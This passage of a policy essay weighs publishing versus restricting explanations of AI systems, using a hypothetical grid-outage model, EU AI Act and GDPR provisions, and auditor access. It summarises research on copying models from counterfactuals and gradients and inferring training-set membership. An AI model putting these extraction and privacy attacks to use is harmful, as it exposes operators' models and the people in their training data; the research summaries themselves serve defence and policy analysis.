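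Few operators would send customers gradients, but they are more likely to send counterfactual explanations. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) showed in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* that attackers can also use these to copy a model. The researchers trained neural networks on three public datasets covering income, reoffending and credit card default. For each query, the attacker received the prediction and one counterfactual, here a similar case with the opposite result. They measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the copy and the original agreed.

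With 250 queries, the copies reached a fidelity of about 90% or more. With 1,000, they reached about 94% for income, 93% for reoffending and 98% for default. An attacker who used predictions alone reached only 81% for income, even with 8,059 queries. Counterfactuals help so much because each one lies just across the boundary between two outcomes, which gives the attacker a case on either side. An attacker who knew nothing about the distribution of the data reached only roughly 85% after 1,000 queries, but this was still higher than the 81% from predictions alone.

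Both experiments let the attacker ask hundreds of questions, which a resident writing to a grid operator cannot do. The danger comes mainly from services that explain any case on demand, as the public simulator discussed earlier would. If the real five-input model were linear and the simulator displayed scores, a visitor could recover the whole formula in six tries. The operator should build the simulator only if it does not mind people knowing the weights.

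### Personal records in the training data

An explanation can also expose the people whose records a developer used to train the model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has someone's record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, for example, a person's presence in the data reveals their diagnosis.

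Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether gradients help an attacker work out if a record was in a model's training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the records it learns from. A small change to one of those records then has little effect on the output, so the numbers in its gradient are small and vary little. The researchers guessed that a record was in the training data if the variance of these numbers fell below a threshold. Half of the tested records were in the training data, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

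The attack beat guessing on shopping histories and on records of hospital stays in Texas, both of which had hundreds or thousands of inputs per record. It failed on images, on census records and on a second hospital dataset with fewer inputs. Overfitting, where a model learns its training data too closely, probably explains much of the difference. The Texas model correctly classified 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, while the census model scored 85% on both. When the attacker could already measure the model's error on each record, Shokri and colleagues detected no further benefit from the explanation.

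Example-based explanations reveal training data directly because they justify an output by showing the training records that influenced it most. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost all of some datasets from such explanations by choosing their queries carefully. People with unusual records, including members of minorities, were at particular risk because such records influence more outputs.

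SmoothGrad, a technique that averages the gradients of many slightly altered versions of an input, made the membership attack no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspected that it did so by making the explanations less faithful. An operator could use SmoothGrad to protect its customers' records and still have its model copied, because Milli and colleagues had found that the technique made practically no difference to that kind of attack.

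### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have extended these attacks to more kinds of explanation. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, compare 25 studies and find that no kind of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. In one study, an attacker who started with no images used gradients to copy a photo classifier to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a similar attack without gradients needed 20 million. In another, an attacker copied a simple breast cancer model in 100 queries, but the same method failed on pixel-level explanations of images.

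Oksuz and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker obtains the explanation:

- The system returns it in answer to the attacker's own query.
- The attacker constructs it from the system's predictions, for example by training a copy and explaining that.
- Someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation written for another person.
- The attacker has privileged access, such as a developer's.
- The developer publishes a global explanation.

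Giving explanations only to approved auditors would stop attackers from requesting them from the system or finding them in a publication. Attackers could still construct their own explanations if outsiders could query the system. The restriction would also create more copies to steal, since the auditors would hold detailed reports.

Each defence is also aimed at particular attacks. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes methods that apply it to counterfactuals and other explanations. Differential privacy is meant to protect people in the data, and Milli and colleagues doubted that it would stop anyone from reconstructing a model. Limiting queries does not help once a report has leaked. Operators can also watch for suspicious patterns of queries, but Aïvodji and colleagues point out that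 their attacker needs few queries, can send them all at once and can spread them over several accounts. Altering the explanations may also achieve little. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues cite, simple alterations changed the accuracy of the stolen copy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

Making models easier to understand can increase the privacy risk. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, reports a study in which membership attacks succeeded more often against decision trees and simplified surrogate models than against black boxes. This finding counts against de Laat's hope that interpretable models would eventually allow publication to everyone.

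These studies probably make explanations look somewhat more dangerous than they are. Oksuz and colleagues say that studies should compare an attacker who has the explanation with the same attacker without it, but many studies also improve the attack method. An attack's average accuracy can also mislead. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) instead tests whether an attacker can identify particular people with few false alarms, which is closer to the risk those people face.

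### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long distrusted secret designs. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and users can change it. Engineers now apply the principle to computer security in general, because designs tend to leak and outsiders who can read a design may find its faults. Shokri and colleagues follow this principle when they assume that an attacker knows the target model's architecture and training settings.

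Some evidence suggests that this assumption is right for learned models. Aïvodji and colleagues found that attackers who knew the target's architecture did not copy it significantly better than attackers who had to try several architectures, so an operator gains very little by hiding only the type of model.

A cipher's users can quickly replace a stolen key and keep the same design, but a learned model has no equivalent of a key because its weights determine every output. Someone who has the weights, or a good copy of the model, can search for inputs that make it fail without sending the operator any suspicious queries. The developer may then have to retrain the model, repeat the tests and revise the safety case. For a car or an aircraft this could take months, and the new model might share the weakness.

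Secrecy can therefore delay attackers, which seems to be the best security argument for restriction. The argument applies to weights and to specific failures that nobody has yet repaired. It is much weaker for a description of what a system is for or why it produced a certain result, and it loses most of its strength once the developer has fixed the fault. Secrecy can also leave people at risk. If braking software misses pedestrians in a certain kind of light, publishing that fact might help an attacker, though few attackers seem likely to use it, and drivers and pedestrians could use it to stay safe.

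The grid operator can follow Kerckhoffs's principle fairly closely. A saboteur who knows that each registered household lowers the score by five points would still have to delete entries from the register to cause a power cut. The operator can prevent that with passwords and access logs, which it needs whether or not the weights are secret. A map showing which lines would black out a city if they failed is harder to protect this way, because the operator can't move the lines after the map is published.

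### When gaming is a real risk

People who game a system want a better result for themselves and usually don't want to break it. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that gaming is a real danger in fewer cases than decision-makers suggest. They do not count honest responses to a disclosure as gaming. A borrower who learns the criteria and pays off a debt has become a better borrower, and an applicant who removes a detail that the system wrongly held against them has corrected an error.

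On their account, a disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on a proxy, or stand-in, that matches the quality it is meant to measure only loosely.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
4. The change improves a person's result without making them more deserving of it.

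A household that cuts its own consumption is not gaming the grid model, because it has really reduced what a power cut would save. Only the count of households that depend on medical equipment clearly meets all four conditions, since people could register falsely. If registration takes only a phone call, publishing the weight on that input might encourage some people to lie. The operator could ask for a doctor's confirmation, which would make the register more accurate and harder to game. Cofone and Strandburg generally prefer to improve the proxy in this way, so that there is less reason to hide it.

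They use hiring to show why accurate proxies are usually hard to game. A charity that wants committed staff could look for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week. Hardly anyone uncommitted would do that to get a job. If the charity asked for only ten hours in total, many uncommitted people could qualify, but the test would be a poor measure of commitment even if it were secret.

Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy can be justified when a system relies on a coincidental link that the people it targets can break. Suppose the police identify members of a gang by watching who enters its hideout. This could be very accurate until the gang found out and moved. Some security systems may depend on similar links. Cofone and Strandburg also concede that a secret, gameable proxy is sometimes the best choice, because a better one would cost too much or be impossible to build.

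### When secrecy serves the decision-maker

A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests and knows things the other does not. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and the agencies and companies that make important decisions about people as its agents. These agents have reason to choose a cheap or convenient proxy if its errors harm others rather than themselves, and then to hide it. Because a bad system is not an acceptable reason for secrecy, they are likely to cite the risk of gaming or the need to protect trade secrets instead.

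Some such claims may be true, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that the person making one should not also judge it. In their example, New York City officials kept the matching process in the school admissions lottery from parents, citing both gaming and trade secrecy.

The usual defence of trade secrets is that companies would invest less in new systems if competitors could copy them. Model extraction shows that the fear of copying has some basis, but Cofone and Strandburg think the defence is often weak for decision-making systems. If a government builds its own model, the public has already paid for it. If it commissions one, the price can cover development. A company that sells a ready-made product has a better case, although patents or being first to market may protect it well enough.

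In most industries, trade secrecy is limited because competitors can take a product apart or invent the same thing independently. These limits are weaker for the grid model, because a competitor cannot buy it and examine it, and may have no way of getting the data behind it. The secret could then last much longer than the developer needs to recover its costs. Buyers also find it hard to judge the quality of such a system even after using it, so the market may reward developers for the wrong things.

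Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argues more modestly in Brookings' *Trade secrets shouldn't shield tech companies' algorithms from oversight* that the authorities should be able to inspect algorithms. She notes that a regulator can assess the health effects of Coca-Cola without a newspaper printing the recipe. Her argument rebuts companies that want to keep their regulators out, but it doesn't support letting residents read the model themselves, and supporters of restriction could adopt it.

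### Making the decision-maker justify secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg want to use a system's mistakes to decide who has to justify what. Every important system would come with an error profile, which gives the rates of two kinds of mistake for the whole population and for different social groups. In their terms, a false positive is a favourable decision that someone did not deserve, and a false negative is an unfavourable one that someone did not deserve. Decision-makers would also publish how favourable and unfavourable decisions fall across groups. What happens next depends on the pattern:

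- **Few errors of either kind, for every group.** The design is probably sound. Gaming is no reason for secrecy unless the decision-maker can explain why the proxy is unusually fragile. A commercial developer's claim to trade secrecy is at its strongest here, though still not unlimited.
- **Many errors of both kinds.** The decision-maker should normally disclose a great deal. There is little valuable innovation to protect, and people who respond to the criteria may be correcting errors as often as creating them.
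- **A moderate number of errors, evenly spread.** This is the hardest case, since the proxy may be loose enough to game. A decision-maker who objects to disclosure has to show why gaming is more likely than honest correction.
- **A moderate number of errors, but many more of one kind or for one group.** There is a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker can rebut by justifying the imbalance.

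An imbalance between two kinds of error can be justified. Refusing food aid to a hungry family is probably worse than giving it to one that could manage, so a good system might make more mistakes of the second kind. But if a system already grants many undeserved benefits and its owner seems untroubled, the owner's sudden concern about gaming is inconsistent and hard to believe. A decision-maker who cannot produce an error profile has failed the minimum standard, and policymakers might ban the system.

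Cofone and Strandburg consider error profiles and outcomes by group always safe to publish. They think a decision-maker can ordinarily also disclose where the training data came from, how well it represents the population, the system's goals, its appropriate and inappropriate uses, how the developer tested it and the plans for monitoring it. More sensitive details could follow in stages if the early disclosures revealed problems, or go only to auditors, an expert agency or, under a court's protective order, the other side's lawyers and experts. They still regard public disclosure as the gold standard. An auditor's interests, like the decision-maker's, may differ from the public's.

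For the grid model, a false negative would be a district that lost power when it should have kept it. If tenants move more often than owners, the register is probably wrong about tenants more often, and error rates by group could reveal this without disclosing any of the model's weights. The operator would have to check a sample of real addresses to calculate those rates, and that check might have found the woman with the ventilator before January.

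The framework does not transfer perfectly to safety-critical systems, because Cofone and Strandburg write about decisions such as hiring, lending and benefits, and barely consider saboteurs. A saboteur would learn almost nothing from an overall error rate, but a detailed breakdown might reveal the exact conditions in which a protective system fails. Serious accidents can also be so rare that there are too few errors to compare between groups. A low error rate is then poor evidence that a design is sound, so a regulator would also need the safety case.

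### Which explanations are dangerous to publish

The danger depends on the form of the explanation, how many explanations a reader can collect, and whether the system's safety relies on anything they reveal. The ratings below are for a system like the grid model, with some personal data and physical infrastructure to protect.

| Kind of explanation | What a hostile reader could gain | Danger if published |
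|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system, its list of inputs and the reasons for choosing them | Ideas for gaming, if an input is easy to fake | Low |
| Overall error rates, and outcomes by social group | Almost nothing | Low |
| One counterfactual about one case | A single clue about the model, and personal details of the recipient | Low once the operator removes the personal details |
| Incident report with scores | The weights, if the model is simple and the report also lists the inputs | Low to moderate; the operator can round or omit some figures |
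| Weights of a simple model | The exact ranking rule | Low if people cannot cheaply fake the inputs; otherwise moderate |
| Simplified global model | An approximate copy, and clues about who was in the training data | Moderate; higher if the data is sensitive |
| Unlimited counterfactuals or gradients on demand | A close copy of the model, sometimes after a few hundred queries or fewer | High if safety or a legitimate trade secret depends on hiding the model |
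| Training records shown as examples | Other people's personal data | High if the records are personal |
| Specific failures that the developer has not repaired | A ready-made method of attack | High until the repair, unless people need the warning to protect themselves |
| Map of critical lines and equipment | Physical targets | High, and lasting |

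## Who must receive an explanation under current law

European law already gives different groups different amounts of information, much as the proposal suggests. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, gives detailed information to operators and public authorities, a short description to the public, and an explanation to some of the people affected by a decision. It gives the public and affected people very little information about systems used in power grids, water supplies and road traffic. Older data protection law gives people a stronger right to an explanation, but only of decisions about them.

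### Which systems the AI Act covers

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. The Act calls an organisation that develops a system a provider and one that uses it a deployer. The grid operator is a deployer, and would also be a provider if it had built the model itself.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, and supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

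Aircraft and cars fall under Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only the Act's classification rule and a few technical articles apply to them. A pedestrian injured by a car with faulty braking software therefore can't use the Act to find out what went wrong. Lawmakers intend to write requirements for AI into the separate laws on aviation and vehicles.

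The main duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Those sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk and the duty to inform operators.

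The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act's remaining provisions began to apply, so somebody could argue that the right already exists. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are not yet in force, so a court might well decide that nobody can use it before December 2027.

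### What operators receive

*Article 13* of the EU's amended AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may endanger health or safety, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system cannot explain individual results is apparently exempt from this requirement.

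Most of this is global explanation. Good instructions might have prevented the accident in January. Article 13 requires specifications for the input data "when appropriate", and a careful provider would have specified how recent the addresses on the medical register had to be.

### What authorities receive

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test a system, as far as they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

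- They need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- They have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or those have proved insufficient.

An authority therefore has to review the documentation before it can see the source code, which protects providers. But the article does not mention a learned model's weights, which for most such models matter far more than the code. The authority can see the weights at once only if they count as documentation rather than source code.

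Article 77 separately allows bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, to obtain documents about any Annex III system if they need them for their work. They can also ask for technical tests if the documents are not enough to establish whether somebody has broken the law. The article does not exclude critical infrastructure. If the grid model disadvantaged disabled people, an equality body with the right powers in national law could ask for the model's documents.

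Before the Omnibus, such a body could request documents without going through another authority, and the European Commission's *Article 77* still shows the earlier wording. Now it has to ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide access and, where necessary, get the material from the provider or deployer "without undue delay". One contact point may be simpler for companies, but the equality body now depends on another authority's speed and cooperation. While the amendment was still a proposal, the *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* from Ireland's human rights and equality commission asked for changes that would let such bodies obtain and use the documents promptly.

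### What authorities must keep secret

Article 78 requires the authorities, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects trade secrets, source code, inspections, court proceedings, classified information, and public and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must store it securely and must delete it when they have finished with it. The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains that confidentiality is meant to ensure trust and cooperation between the authorities. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it.)

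The rules are strictest for police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own systems. Their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it or a copy. This closely resembles the restricted explanation that supporters propose, but lawmakers did not apply it to power grids.

Article 78 still lets authorities issue warnings, and it does not protect trade secrets where EU trade secrets law allows disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The article covers only information that people obtain while applying the Act, so it does not stop the grid operator from publishing its own incident report.

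Like the IEEE's draft transparency standard, the Act mostly sets minimums. The proposal would go further if it barred operators from telling the public more than the minimum.

### Three kinds of register

Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them or putting them into use. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what an entry contains, including the system's purpose, a "basic and concise description" of its inputs and operating logic, and usually the instructions for use. The public could therefore read a hiring system provider's instructions to employers. Public authorities must also register their own use of a system, with a summary of its expected effects on fundamental rights.

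The European Commission's *Article 49* contains two exceptions. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Each country registers safety components of critical infrastructure at national level rather than in the EU database.

Article 49 does not specify what a national entry must contain or whether the public may see it, so a country could publish a useful description of every such system or keep the whole list secret. A secret register could make the grid model a fairly deep secret on Pozen's scale, since residents might not know there was anything to ask about.

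### The right to an explanation, and its exception

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk system when the deployer bases a decision about them on the system's output. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them about as seriously, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

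The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not the model's inner workings. The explanation is therefore more like the grid operator's letter to the resident than the operator's full documentation. EU or national law can create exceptions, and the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers the systems in Annex III "with the exception of systems listed under point 2", which are safety components of critical infrastructure. It also does not cover products under Annex I, such as aircraft, cars and medical devices.

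Article 86 still covers a few safety-critical systems listed in Annex III, such as software that prioritises emergency calls or sorts emergency patients by urgency. If such software wrongly gave someone a low priority, that person could ask the hospital or ambulance service for an explanation. Article 86 gives no such right to someone harmed by the failure of a grid safety system.

The recitals do not give a reason for this difference. Recital 171, which introduces the right, refers only to "certain" high-risk systems. According to Recital 55, infrastructure systems are high-risk because their failure can endanger life and health on a large scale. That seems a better reason to require explanations of these systems than to exempt them.

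The drafting history doesn't settle the question either. The Commission originally proposed no right to an explanation because it expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most errors. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) says the right later entered the Act with little discussion of its implications.

Lawmakers may have exempted infrastructure systems from Article 86 for security, or because they assumed that these systems do not make decisions about individuals. Both reasons are guesses. An explanation might help a saboteur, but Article 86 requires only a general account of one decision, which would rarely be much use to an attacker, and governments can already make exceptions for sensitive cases. The second reason fits the Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, which has the same exemption. But if infrastructure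 systems never made decisions about individuals, the exemption would be unnecessary, because the right only covers people who are subject to a decision.

### The January power cut under the AI Act

The grid model would be high-risk only if it counted as a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (May 2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

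An Irish law firm summarises the part on infrastructure in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). An infrastructure system must meet three conditions to be high-risk:

1. The provider intends it to be a safety component.
2. Its intended use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed services, such as the electricity supply.
3. The government has designated the organisation that uses it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

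The grid model clearly meets the second condition, and a regional operator could well meet the third. Outsiders may have trouble finding out whether it does, however. The draft says that organisations need not reveal their designation even to the companies that supply their AI, so they probably would not have to tell a resident either.

The first condition is difficult to apply. The draft covers systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, including by limiting harm or reducing its consequences, but excludes systems that only inform, organise or optimise. For example, a system that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk, while one that forecasts demand is not if separate equipment handles safety.

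The grid model falls between these examples. It helps controllers make emergency power cuts, which protect the network from collapse. But cutting any three large districts might protect the network equally well. If so, the model only determines which districts lose power and would not be a safety component.

The Omnibus may have strengthened the case for including it. Under a new clause in the Act's definition, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The model takes account of hospitals and home medical equipment, presumably to reduce the risk to patients. The draft guidelines came out two months before this amendment became law, so the final version may treat such cases differently.

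The woman with the ventilator probably has no right to an explanation under Article 86, however the model is classified. If the model is a safety component, the exception for point 2 removes the right. If it isn't, the model is probably not high-risk, and the right never applied. Classification matters more to the authorities, who get access to the file only if the model is high-risk.

McCann FitzGerald explains that the new duties do not apply to systems already in use before 2 December 2027 until their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private grid operator could therefore run its present model for many years without meeting the duties.

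### A right to an explanation in data protection law

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people see the personal data that an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it did.

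A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, refused to say much about it and claimed that its method was a trade secret. It did tell CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, despite the poor rating.

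An Austrian court ruled that the company had to explain CK's score, but there was disagreement over what the explanation had to include. A second court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her data, the value assigned to each factor and the intervals the company used. The expert also thought she should receive a list of the scores the company had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR required the company to disclose.

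The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, because people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of a system did not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be sufficient, telling her how the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

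This supports de Laat's view that affected people need an explanation of their own case more than a copy of the model. It also suits companies that worry about leaks.

The Court also held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person should see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court found this unlawful because a country cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

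This procedure partly supports the case for restriction, because an official checks the sensitive detail and may keep some of it from the person concerned. But the official must consider each case, and the GDPR says that protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information. A law that reserved every detailed explanation for auditors, and gave people like CK nothing, would not meet these conditions.

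The judgment does not cover secrets that protect public security, an issue the Court had considered in a 2022 case on airline passenger data, C-817/19. The GDPR lets lawmakers restrict the right of access for purposes such as security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of people's rights. An operator with a real fear of sabotage therefore has a better argument than Dun & Bradstreet had, if a law supports it.

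The Viennese court had also worried that the right would be worthless if companies could give false explanations. The Court of Justice required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why its account differed from the actual result, but did not say that CK could have everything she needed to check the answer herself. The word "actually" seems to rule out a plausible explanation made up afterwards. Companies that rely on post-hoc explanations may find this standard hard to meet.

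### Systems that decide nothing about a named person

AlgoSoc sets out three conditions for the GDPR right: the decision must rest solely on automated processing, involve personal data, and have legal or similarly serious effects on the person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court read the first condition broadly, holding that an automated score can count as the decision if it plays a determining role in what a human does next.

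The power cut clearly meets the third condition and may meet the first. Controllers made the cut themselves, but they had only minutes and followed the ranking exactly, so a court could conclude that the decision was in effect automated.

The main obstacle is the requirement that the data be personal. The medical register contains names and addresses, but the model received only a count for each district. According to AlgoSoc, the right does not cover, for example, aggregated data that no longer identifies anyone. The model also ranked a district, so the operator could say that it made no decision about this woman in particular. She could reply that the count came from personal records and that cutting off her ventilator was a decision that affected her. Her argument is reasonable, but I do not expect it to succeed under the Court's reasoning in CK's case, which concerned the use of CK's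 own data to produce a result about CK.

The ordinary right of access may help her more. She could ask to see her entry in the register and have the old address corrected, whether or not anyone had made an automated decision. The organisation holding her data must also tell her what it uses the data for. She might have found the error before January, but only if she had known the register existed and thought to check it.

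The GDPR right applies even less to braking software, because the software makes no decision about a pedestrian it fails to detect, even if the car's camera records that person. Article 86 was meant to fill some of the gaps in the GDPR, and AlgoSoc expects it to be useful where a system only advises a human or uses no personal data. Many infrastructure systems fit that description, but the exception for point 2 excludes them.

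### Whether the Act's secrecy weakens accountability

While the Act was still a proposal, a group of European scholars of law and public accountability argued that it treated communication as transparency. They defined transparency as letting outsiders see the material itself, and communication as telling outsiders about it, which lets the organisation under scrutiny choose what to say. They feared that providers would write flattering explanations that no outsider could check.

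The scholars also objected to the authorities' duty of confidentiality. Authorities depend on journalists, researchers and campaigners to alert them to problems, and parliaments and courts depend partly on the authorities' findings. The scholars argued that if authorities cannot share information, public debate will lack necessary facts.

Lawmakers changed the proposal considerably before adopting it, so some of these criticisms are out of date:

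| Criticism of the proposal | The Act now | Effect on the grid model, if it is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people have no right to information | Article 86 creates a right to an explanation | None, because of the exception for point 2 |
| Affected people cannot complain to the authorities | Article 85 lets anyone complain who has grounds to suspect a breach | Residents can complain, but may not know enough to do so |
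| Users report faults to the provider, not the authorities | Article 26 makes deployers report serious incidents to both | The operator would have to report a serious incident |
| The database does not show who uses a system | Public authorities must register their use | None, because infrastructure is not in the EU database |
| Providers decide what "sufficiently transparent" means | Article 13 keeps the phrase | The provider still has wide discretion |
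| Authorities cannot freely share what they learn | Article 78 keeps the duty of confidentiality | Residents may never see the authority's findings |

The final Act narrowed the authorities' access to source code. Under the proposal, an authority could see it if it needed the code to assess compliance. The final Act also requires that other methods have failed first.

The criticism is therefore much weaker now for hiring or credit systems, but still strong for infrastructure. Lawmakers added a right to an explanation for affected people and a public record of use, but exempted infrastructure from both. Residents can now complain about an infrastructure system, but they have no right to the facts that would support a complaint.

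There are reasonable grounds for confidentiality, since providers may be more candid with an authority that keeps their secrets, and some of the material could help attackers. But neither reason requires an authority to hide the kind of fault it found, such as an outdated register. Article 78 seems to allow the authority to disclose this, but does not oblige it to publish anything.

The scholars also suggested that public bodies use their contracts to make suppliers give up secrecy. A publicly owned grid operator buying a model could do this without new legislation by insisting on the right to publish incident reports.

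### China's algorithm filings

China divides information between the state and the public more explicitly, through a filing system. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, within ten working days of launching such a service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to publish.

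The regulator receives the self-assessment, while the public gets a short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. The company must also display its filing number and a link to the public information. The regulator published its first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022.

These rules cover apps such as video and shopping services, so they are not a direct model for power grids. But they show that a state can keep the details of a system confidential and still tell the public that it exists and roughly what it does. The EU guarantees the public a similar description of hiring systems, but not of safety components in the electricity supply.

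The Chinese public has to rely on summaries that the companies write. The regulator that reads the full filings also censors the internet, so it may examine an algorithm's effect on public opinion more closely than faults that harm users.

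## How auditors are approved and what they are allowed to see

When only approved auditors can see explanations of a system, the public relies on them to check it. If an auditor misses a fault, or finds one and keeps quiet, residents may be worse off than if nobody had checked, because a certificate can persuade them that they need no precautions. A state licence is therefore only part of what makes an auditor useful.

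### Four conditions

An auditor who checks a system on the public's behalf has to meet four conditions:

1. Approval: a public authority has authorised the auditor.
2. Independence: nobody with a stake in the result can reward the auditor for a favourable report or punish it for an unfavourable one.
3. Competence: the auditor has the skills, methods and time to find the faults that matter.
4. Access: the auditor can see the records, test the systems and question the people that the work requires.

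An auditor can easily meet some of these requirements and fail others. The grid operator's chief engineer understands the model and can open every file, but works for the operator. A professor of power engineering at a foreign university is independent and knows the subject, but can read only what the operator publishes. An accountancy firm might have state approval, no ties to the operator and a right to see everything, but not know how a power network collapses. A consultancy that helped build the model could get a licence, but would then be judging its own work.

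Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. People who understand a new kind of system have often worked for the companies that build it. An auditor who spends months inside a company learns a great deal about it, but may come to see its staff as colleagues.

Ensuring that auditors are competent is particularly hard with AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct tests that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement about the main risks. In 2025 a trade group, the Business Software Alliance, told California's legislature that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for professional conduct and sufficient resources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) responds that many auditing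 firms already exist, largely because a 2021 New York City law requires audits of hiring software. This only partly answers the concern for safety-critical systems, because testing hiring software for bias does little to prepare an auditor to examine a power grid.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Black-box access, which lets an examiner send inputs to a system and see its outputs, is sometimes enough to find a common fault. In 2020 Twitter users, who could see only the cropped pictures, noticed that the company's automatic cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter later confirmed the bias, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

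Rare faults are much harder to find by random testing. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases and an auditor tests *n* cases at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 3,000 tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above one in 1,000. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests, and they would have to resemble real use of the system.

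With white-box access, auditors can also inspect a system's code, weights and internal workings. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors of advanced models needed this access, when most had only black-box access. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They can also study the model's internal signals, or train it further to see whether dangerous abilities that the developer suppressed come back. Casper and colleagues thought companies could allow this without giving the weights away, for example by having auditors work through a secure interface or on the company's premises.

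How much more an auditor can learn from a model's weights than from black-box queries depends on the system. If the grid model is linear, the weights would add nothing to what six queries reveal. For a large neural network in a car's braking system, the weights could reveal far more than queries would.

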